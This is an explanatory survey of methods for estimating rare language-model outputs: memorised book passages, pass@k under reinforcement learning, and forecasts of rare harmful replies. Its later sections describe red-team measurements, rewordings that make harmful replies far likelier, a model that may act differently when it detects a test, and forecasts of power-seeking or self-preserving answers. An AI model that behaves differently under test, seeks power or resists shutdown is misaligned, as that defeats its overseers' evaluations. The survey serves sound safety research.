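The researchers already have the passage, so they can run the model over it once, without generating any text, and read off the probability of each correct token, adjusted for temperature and truncation. The at-least-once formula then gives the chance of seeing the passage in a given number of attempts. Hayes and colleagues also drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results matched the calculation.

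A single greedy continuation can miss a passage that the model has memorised. Suppose that at one point the model assigns a probability of 55% to a wrong token and 45% to the right one. After the wrong token, the text could continue in hundreds of ways, each with a probability below 1%. After the right one, the model almost always completes the passage. Greedy decoding never produces the memorised passage in this case because it always picks the wrong token, even though the passage is by far the most likely continuation as a whole.

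Hayes and colleagues found a training passage that the open model Pythia 12B can reproduce but that a greedy test would count as not memorised. The model's greedy continuation matched the passage for 36 tokens and then diverged, because the correct next token was only the second most likely. With ordinary sampling from the 40 most likely tokens, the model would reproduce the whole continuation 16.2% of the time. The greedy test missed more text in larger models and when a passage had appeared more often in training.

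Greedy decoding can also make a passage look easier to reproduce than it is. Suppose each token in a 50-token passage is the model's top choice, with a probability of 60%. Greedy decoding would reproduce the passage exactly, while sampling would do so about eight times in a trillion attempts.

The method also works for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in varying orders instead of writing from left to right. Because the probability depends on the order, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) average it over several runs in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. They found that these models reproduced less personal information from their training data than comparable left-to-right models did.

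### How much of a book a model has memorised

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the calculation to 200 books and 14 open models. They chose half of the books at random from Books3, a collection that several developers are known to have trained on. The other half included popular books and works by authors who had sued Meta.

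The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from every tenth character of each book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They used a temperature of 1 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each position. A passage counted as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token.

The table shows how much of two books the models could reproduce in such pieces at three higher thresholds.

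| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
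| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

These figures depend on giving the model the 50 tokens before each piece. They are weak evidence of how often the text would appear in an ordinary conversation, and they do not show that a model can produce a whole book in one run. Cooper and colleagues tested whole-book generation separately, and Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly the entire *Harry Potter* book from the first few words of its first chapter, without random sampling.

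Exact matching probably understates how much a model has memorised, because a passage fails if a single word or punctuation mark differs. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts continuations within five small edits of the original. One passage had an exact-match probability of zero, but its near matches had a combined probability of 86%. A single version with one edit accounted for 63%.

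Commercial models can also hold long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced *1984* and the same *Harry Potter* book almost word for word. In most of the other experiments, the output matched part of the book's first chapter and then diverged from it. The researchers usually made only one attempt per book, so they treat their results as a loose lower bound.

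### Long matches and lucky answers

A probability of 0.1% would be weak evidence that a model has learned a record label, but it is strong evidence that it has memorised a 50-token passage. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the same output would be if the model had never learned it.

Cooper and colleagues measured how likely Llama models were to produce passages they had not seen, using books published after the models' training data ended. In one of these books, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around one in 10 quadrillion, some ten trillion times below the study's 0.1% threshold. A model that had not seen the book would therefore almost never reach the threshold by chance.

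A short answer can easily be right by chance, like the birthday in the earlier example or some of KnowSum's theorem names. If a model has no information about a musician but picks evenly among 200 record labels that include the right one, it would almost certainly produce the right label at least once in 1,000 samples.

Gekhman and colleagues' results may include many such guesses. At least one sampled answer was correct for 44% of questions, but the classifier selected a correct answer for only 24%. The researchers suggest that some of the other correct answers may have been guesses. The classifier could also have missed correct answers that were not guesses.

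One way to tell whether a rare answer reflects knowledge of a musician or a guess is to ask the same kind of question about other musicians. Suppose the model names a particular record label in 5% of its answers about one musician. If it names that label equally often for everyone else, it has probably learned only that the label is common. If it names the label in only 0.01% of its answers about everyone else, it has probably learned something about that musician, even though the answer is still rare.

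A long match can be misleading too if the text is easy to predict. A model that continues a list of numbers from 1 to 50 has not necessarily memorised that list. Even a match with distinctive text does not show where the model learned it. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could still reproduce parts of one book in the study. Those parts were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which it had probably learned from other sources.

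## Correct solutions that appear only after many attempts

Solutions to mathematics and programming problems fall somewhere between the name of a record label and a 50-token passage from a book in how easily a model can produce them by luck. The final answer may be a single number, which a model can guess, but the working can run to thousands of tokens. A program can check the answer, so researchers can sample a thousand attempts at a problem and count the correct ones.

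### Pass@k and its estimator

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a single fresh sample is correct with probability p, this is the at-least-once formula again:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. At large k, researchers often call it coverage.

In practice p is unknown, and researchers have only n samples, of which c are correct. Putting c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. The usual estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), instead works out how often k samples picked at random from the n would all be wrong:

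pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of ten samples is correct, a random five will include it half the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting 1/10 into the first formula would give 41%.

The estimator is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. When k equals the number of samples n, it gives 100% if any sample is correct and 0% if none is. If both are 1,024, a problem with one correct sample counts as much as a problem the model always solves.

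### Why the average can mislead

Two models with the same accuracy on one attempt can differ greatly when given many attempts. The table shows three hypothetical models on a benchmark of two problems.

| Model | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 2% | 6% | 55% | 99.7% |
| Second | 12% | 0% | 6% | 44% | 50% |
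| Third | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 50% | 51% |

The first two models score the same with one attempt, but extra attempts help the second on only one problem. The third model could be the result of training the first in a way that made one solution almost certain and the other extremely rare. It does far better than either with one attempt, but worse than the first from 14 attempts onwards.

At large k, average pass@k is roughly the share of problems with a success rate well above 1/k. Pass@1,024 therefore depends mostly on problems with success rates around one in a thousand, and these rates are the hardest to measure.

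Interest in these large values of k grew in 2024, when Brown and colleagues, in *Large Language Monkeys*, studied repeated sampling as a way to use more computation when answering. That year, the DeepSeekMath developers noticed that reinforcement learning could raise pass@1 without raising pass@k, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

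A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Unit tests can do this for code. For a mathematics problem with an unknown answer, a majority vote would discard a solution that appears once in 256 attempts.

### Whether training adds solutions or makes them likelier

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each attempt. They tested mathematics, programming and image-based problems. Training for mathematics began from base models, mainly from the Qwen 2.5 family, while training for the other two began from models that already followed instructions.

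The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

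Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions likelier and adds no new ones. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the problems that the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's responses a low perplexity, which is

PPL = exp[ −(1/T) Σ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

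for a response of T tokens. Low perplexity means that each token is fairly predictable on average.

The perplexity test is weaker evidence than the subset result. It covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model, and a solution made of predictable tokens can still be unlikely as a whole. For example, a 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. The test shows that the trained model's solutions resemble what the base model tends to write, but it does not measure how often the base model would find a correct one.

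Raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's output diversity improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher. Sharper token probabilities therefore don't fully explain the lost solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k tested, so training can increase a small model's coverage when the solutions come from another model.

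### Right answers with wrong working

The base models' lead at large k would mean little if their extra successes came from luck. Lucky guesses are very likely on some benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives four options for each, so blind guessing would give a pass@16 of 99%. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a Qwen 3 base model scored 91% on GPQA at k = 16 and 100% at k = 1,024. After training on mathematics, it scored 84% and 97.5% at the same values of k. A model can lose coverage on such a test just by settling on one option.

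Even though AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, a program that picked one uniformly at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. It would get at least one correct answer on about 19 of 30 problems. Language models do not guess uniformly, and their guesses may be better or worse than that. Still, a single correct answer in 1,024 attempts is about what blind guessing would produce.

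Researchers have known since at least 2022 that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) introduced a mathematics model called Minerva, whose pass@256 on a set of competition problems was 84.5%. The researchers inspected solutions to problems where only one of the 256 samples had the correct answer, and estimated that about 30% of these solutions had faulty reasoning. After excluding such cases, they estimated that pass@256 was still above 68%.

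Flawed reasoning is also common in ordinary correct answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) rated the reasoning as flawed in 50% to 69% of correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These figures depend on the paper's scoring threshold and do not separate rare successes from other correct answers.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand the correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They counted a problem as genuinely solved if at least one correct answer had sound reasoning.

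| Problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| School-level word problems | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

So most of these rare successes were real, though the AIME sample is tiny and leaves out one unclear case.

Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions and, as a result, viewed base models less favourably. They counted an attempt as successful only if the answer and the reasoning were correct, so c in the estimator becomes the number of attempts that pass both tests. On ordinary pass@k, their 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version, as in the earlier study. Under the stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but it showed no gain on the Minerva benchmark.

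Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters as the judge and confirmed some of its decisions by hand. Any such judge is more likely to approve at least one flawed solution when there are many attempts. If it approved each flawed solution with 5% probability, it would approve at least one of 40 about 87% of the time. The researchers reduced this risk by judging each solution several times and trying different voting rules.

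Lucky guesses probably explain much of the base models' advantage on AIME, but not the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

### Coverage can rise or fall

The newer evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was already an assistant model, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and drew 1,024 samples per test problem. CodeContests consists of programming problems, and BoxNet problems require a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets.

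| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Solved in 1,024 attempts before | Solved in 1,024 attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Qwen, CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 238 of 377 | 240 of 377 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
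| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Qwen's AIME changes rest on very few correct samples. The two 2024 problems it solved only before training had three correct samples and one. The two 2025 problems it solved only after training had 24 and one. If a problem's true success rate is one in 1,024, a second set of 1,024 samples from the same model has a 37% chance of containing no correct answer. For a rate of three in 1,024, the chance is 5%. Only the change from zero to 24 is clearly more than luck. The totals changed because both problems moved in the same direction each year, which would happen half the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

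Other results are too large to be due to chance. Gemma solved all 16 of the BoxNet problems it had solved before, plus 14 new ones. On one of the new problems, it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. But its pass@1 fell, because it lost 2,819 correct answers on the old problems and gained only 1,011 on the new ones.

Training can also make a model fail problems it could solve before. Cheng and colleagues trained another version of Qwen on mathematics and code together. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of all pairwise differences among up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, so a user would typically succeed within a few tries. The trained version never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the trained version succeeded 74 times and the base model never did. Overall, the trained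 version failed 22 problems that the base model had solved and solved 12 that the base model had not, while pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

They also sorted solutions by method, taking 16 solutions per question from each model on 240 questions. Training on mathematics reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method absent from the base model's 16. Those methods may not be new to the base model, since a method it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

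*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports a large gain on a different kind of task, in which an agent searches a collection of documents repeatedly before answering. In one test, the agent writes reports on biomedical questions, and each report is scored by how many of the required points it contains. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the better of two reports scored higher on average than the best of 16 from the starting model.

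The researchers describe this as solving in two attempts what the starting model could not solve in 16. But the scores are graded averages over 65 questions, so the gain could come from more complete reports on questions the starting model had already partly answered. Sixteen attempts is also few compared with Yue and colleagues' experiments, where the starting models often took the lead only with tens or hundreds of attempts.

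For a second agent, the researchers tracked individual training questions. The starting model had failed some of these in all 16 attempts, and they were excluded from training. After training, 37.2% of them had at least one success. Some of these successes would have occurred without training. If each question had a true success rate of 3%, 39% of them would show at least one success in a new set of 16 attempts. Drawing a second set from the starting model would have measured how much of the change was luck. Accuracy also improved on other questions, a third of which went from partly to fully solved. This suggests that much of the improvement was real.

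### How training can lose a rare solution

In theory, a reward for correct answers should never make them rarer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and β at 0.1, the optimum given earlier raises a success rate of 1% to 99.6%. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that coverage falls because training uses only a small group of attempts at a time, often eight, rather than the whole distribution.

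A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes an attempt more likely if its value is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets about +2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

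| True success rate | Chance that all eight attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 0.2% | 98.4% |

Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and concentrate the model's outputs. In Zhou's account, this can make a rare solution even rarer before any group contains it. Losses should therefore be greatest on problems with success rates between about 0.2% and 10%, which the model can solve given many attempts but often fails to solve in a group of eight.

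Missed groups alone are not enough to explain a loss. If a problem with a 1% success rate comes up 20 times in training, with eight attempts each time, there is only a 20% chance that all 160 attempts fail. The explanation therefore works only if the drift happens quickly, and Zhou did not track individual solutions during training to check this.

Three training runs of a Qwen model partly fit the prediction. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% on average, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. Zhou reports a much larger loss of 39 points on problems in the vulnerable range. However, Zhou counts 654 lost problems in that range and only 201 in the whole set, so the paper's figures for where the losses occur are unreliable.

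Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, put the blame on continued training on problems the model can already solve. The benefit to pass@k of a small increase in p is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

times that increase. At a success rate of one in eight, pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%, so further training on the problem cannot raise it but can still narrow the model's outputs. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Zhou's one run that stopped early also kept more coverage for the same pass@1.

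Zhou sampled the base model eight times on each problem and, if every attempt failed, replaced the reward on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This raised pass@256 to 73.0%. Yuan and colleagues took what looks like the opposite approach and trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 also rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their reward for a wrong attempt is −1 rather than 0, which presumably lets a group of failures push the model away from those mistakes. Both results support the idea that ordinary training harms coverage through its side effects on hard problems.

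Yuan and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The average can therefore fall even when the model solves new problems, much as Qwen's gains and losses on CodeContests partly cancelled out.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a similar explanation for why results differ between subjects. They find that training on hard problems widens coverage the most, but that long training on them makes the model forget easier ones. Forgetting can outweigh the gains if the starting model is strong in a subject, while a weak model has little to forget and so still improves. This explanation fits Qwen's gains on BoxNet and the frequent losses in mathematics, but not Gemma's falling pass@1 on BoxNet.

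Other methods aim at coverage directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) rewards a group of attempts for its best one, and reports a 5.2% higher pass@256 on one Qwen model than an earlier method of this kind. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first uses a teacher's guidance on a few problems that the model almost never solves, so that some attempts succeed and reinforcement learning can reward them. Pass@256 then improves more consistently than with reinforcement learning alone.

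### Very rare or absent

No number of failed attempts can show that a solution has zero probability. After 1,024 failures, a success rate of up to about 0.29% is plausible at 95% confidence. The true rate might be one in 400 or one in a trillion. It is never zero unless sampling truncates the model's distribution.

In a literal sense, then, training can only make existing solutions more likely. The dispute matters in practice only when it is about how much more likely they become. Raising a success rate from 1% to 50% saves a user some attempts, but raising it from one in a trillion to 50% gives the user a solution that no feasible amount of sampling would have found.

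Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, adds that a model may be able to carry out every step of a solution and still almost never produce the whole. Qu cites earlier experiments in which models learned two functions, f and g, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)), a combination withheld from the earlier training. In Qu's own tests on three small models, reinforcement learning could fail to improve a model at all, even one that had mastered the steps, when no complete solution came up in training. A modest number of worked combinations led to some successes, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

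Sampling complete solutions can't show whether a model lacks a necessary step or rarely puts the steps together. Qu therefore proposes testing each step separately, with the earlier results supplied. A model that passes every test but fails 1,024 full attempts probably needs practice in combining steps. One that fails a test needs to learn that step first, unless the test was badly designed.

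## Estimating unwanted behaviour too rare to sample

No number of harmless replies can show that a harmful one has zero probability. A large chatbot service answers billions of messages a day, so a harmful reply with a one-in-a-million probability would appear thousands of times.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that a behaviour has probability p in each test and that the tests are independent. By the same reasoning as in the at-least-once formula, all n tests come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which deals with side effects in small medical trials, sets this probability equal to a chosen error rate and solves for p. With an error rate of 5%,

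(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an unwanted behaviour has probability p per sample, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A higher p would make the chance of seeing none less than 5%, so 3/n is the approximate upper limit on p at 95% confidence.

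If 10,000 tests show no unwanted behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 cases, but the same test result is also consistent with none. If the true rate is one in a million, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of showing no cases, while a million uses have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million tests with no cases.

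Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favours one harm rate over another. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, a clean result is 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The same benchmark can therefore give good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

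The limit also assumes that someone would have noticed the behaviour if it had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects before accepting that there were none. If a judge misses half of all harmful replies, the limit on their true rate doubles to about 6/n.

The limit covers only prompts like those in the test. A thousand near-copies of one prompt reveal little about other prompts. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, more clean results from the same kind of test do not help estimate its behaviour outside tests.

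### Unlikely replies and unusual prompts

A behaviour can be rare because the reply is unlikely or because the prompt that triggers it is. Suppose two models each receive a million different prompts. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a threat on every prompt. The second always produces a threat on one particular prompt and never on the others. Both average one threat per million prompts, but sampling a single ordinary prompt several million times will probably reveal the threat in the first model and will never reveal it in the second.

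In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models and had another model judge the replies. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced one greedy reply to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also found failures at every temperature it tested, and one to three samples would have missed many of them.

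False alarms could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests. But the judge used for both models flagged at least one Olmo reply to only 17.9% of the requests, so false alarms at a similar rate can't explain most of Llama's 74.0%.

The probability of a harmful reply also depends heavily on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the rewording that gave the highest of the 25 estimates. A typical rewording changes the probability less. But a reply that is very unlikely for one prompt can be common for another with nearly the same meaning, so a developer has to consider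 both the reply's rarity for a given prompt and the rarity of prompts that often produce it.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. Their method has six steps:

1. Draw m prompts at random from the kind that users will send.
2. For each prompt, estimate p, the probability that a reply shows the behaviour.
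3. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Keep the ten highest scores and note what share S of the prompts scored at least as high. For the top score, S is 1/m.
5. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln S = aψ + b.
6. For a larger number of prompts n, set S to 1/n, read the score off the line and turn it back into a probability.

A straight line is reasonable because, for a broad class of distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises. This result comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows.

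Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a probability of at least one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) and the top prompt has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved from 8 to 4 for a tenfold increase in rarity. On the fitted line it keeps halving:

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who took one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Yet the forecast is that some prompt among 100,000 would produce the behaviour one time in ten. Adding up the risk over all prompts gives a second forecast, the chance that at least one reply in the deployment shows the behaviour. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

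Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

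A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, did worse, evidently because ordinary prompts are a poor guide to the worst ones. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 250 on average, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different system prompts, the instructions that developers write. The average error of these forecasts was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the questions were multiple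 choice, and the researchers warn that the answers may not match what the model does in open-ended situations.

The line is fitted to only ten points, so one odd prompt in the test can tilt it. A small test may also miss the rare prompts most likely to trigger the behaviour. If one rare phrase triggers it and no test prompt contains that phrase, the ten highest scores won't reflect the risk, and the line will be wrong however well it fits them. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, which fails when users find new applications or attackers adapt. The longest extrapolations tested covered three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six.

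Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts using better estimates of each prompt's probability, and their forecasts closely matched the results. However, they used 30% of their 7,725 reworded prompts to predict the other 70%, extrapolating by little more than a factor of two. They also split the prompts at random, so rewordings of the same request must often have been in both sets. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the forecast as a training target, so that a few tasks predict an agent's worst results on many others.

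### Sampling from a different distribution

Jones and colleagues need a probability for each prompt, and ordinary sampling is an expensive way to get a small one. Importance sampling is cheaper. It draws from a second distribution in which the behaviour is common, and then corrects for the change. If P is the original distribution and Q the second one, each harmful sample y counts as

w(y) = P(y) / Q(y),

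and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples, including the harmless ones.

For example, suppose a model can give two harmful replies, X and Y, to a prompt, and an altered version of the model gives them far more often.

| Reply | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight | Expected count in 100 samples | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0008 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 10 | 0.08 |
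| Y | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.02 |

The weights add up to 0.10, and dividing by 100 gives 0.001, the correct probability. With 100 samples from the original model, the researchers would have a 90% chance of seeing neither reply. They only need to compute the probability, under both versions of the model, of each reply they draw, so they don't need to know X and Y in advance.

The method becomes unreliable when the altered version makes some of the harmful replies too rare. Suppose a third harmful reply, Z, has a probability of 0.004 in the original version and 0.00001 in the altered one. The true total is then 0.005, but 99.9% of the time Z will not appear in 100 samples, and the estimate will be about 0.001. When Z does appear, its weight of 400 pushes the estimate above 4, which is impossible for a probability. The average over many repetitions would still be 0.005, but almost every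 estimate will be far from it.

Angell and colleagues applied this to fixed prompts by sampling from a version of each model whose internal computations they had altered to make harmful replies more common. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also report far smaller probabilities, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, but could not check estimates that low against ordinary sampling because they drew only 10,000 ordinary samples per request.

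### Probabilities down to one in a billion

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies models that always output their most probable next token, so an output is rare only if the inputs that produce it are rare. Wu and Hilton drew random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often the model would output a particular token. They chose tokens that the model outputs between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs.

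To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran three very small models on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model runs, so ordinary sampling would produce even the most common target output less than once on average.

Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. They favour inputs that raise the model's score for the target token, then reweight the results to correct for this. One method treats each position in the input separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. This second method did better on the larger models.

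The other approach estimates the probability from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The better of two such methods splits each activation into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts have unusual values, each of which occurs in one input in 10,000. About six or seven of the 65,536 inputs will have each value, but almost certainly none will have both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 of which will have both values, so the estimate is one in 100 million. This is too low if the two values tend to occur together in real inputs, and too high if they never do.

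Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find an input that produces the behaviour, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this idea by calculating how activations are distributed without running any samples. For probabilities below one divided by the number of samples, this calculation beat every sampling method tested, but only in networks with random, untrained weights.

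These experiments were much simpler than estimating a chatbot's behaviour. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and the outputs were single tokens, whereas a harmful act by a real system usually takes a long reply or a series of actions.

### How to score an estimate of nearly zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026) object to the way Wu and Hilton compared their methods. Their paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, appeared in July. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as

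p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is exact and infinite when it is zero. The importance-sampling methods often return zero, because they find no input that works. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In practice nobody has the true probabilities, so the published ranking partly reflects a correction that real users could not make.

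The score also treats errors unequally. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Parulekar and Liu replace it with

B(p, q) = ∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where the small number ε keeps the penalty finite when q is zero and α sets how much worse it is to guess too low. An α of about 1.5 treats the two kinds of error roughly equally. An α of 2 with no ε gives the old score.

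They also propose a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event becomes six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them and varies the copies.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, Wu and Hilton's method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might therefore prefer their method, while one deciding which of a hundred possible failures to investigate first would probably prefer the less biased one. The benchmark itself is also uncertain, since a probability of one in a billion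 is based on about four cases in 4.3 billion inputs.

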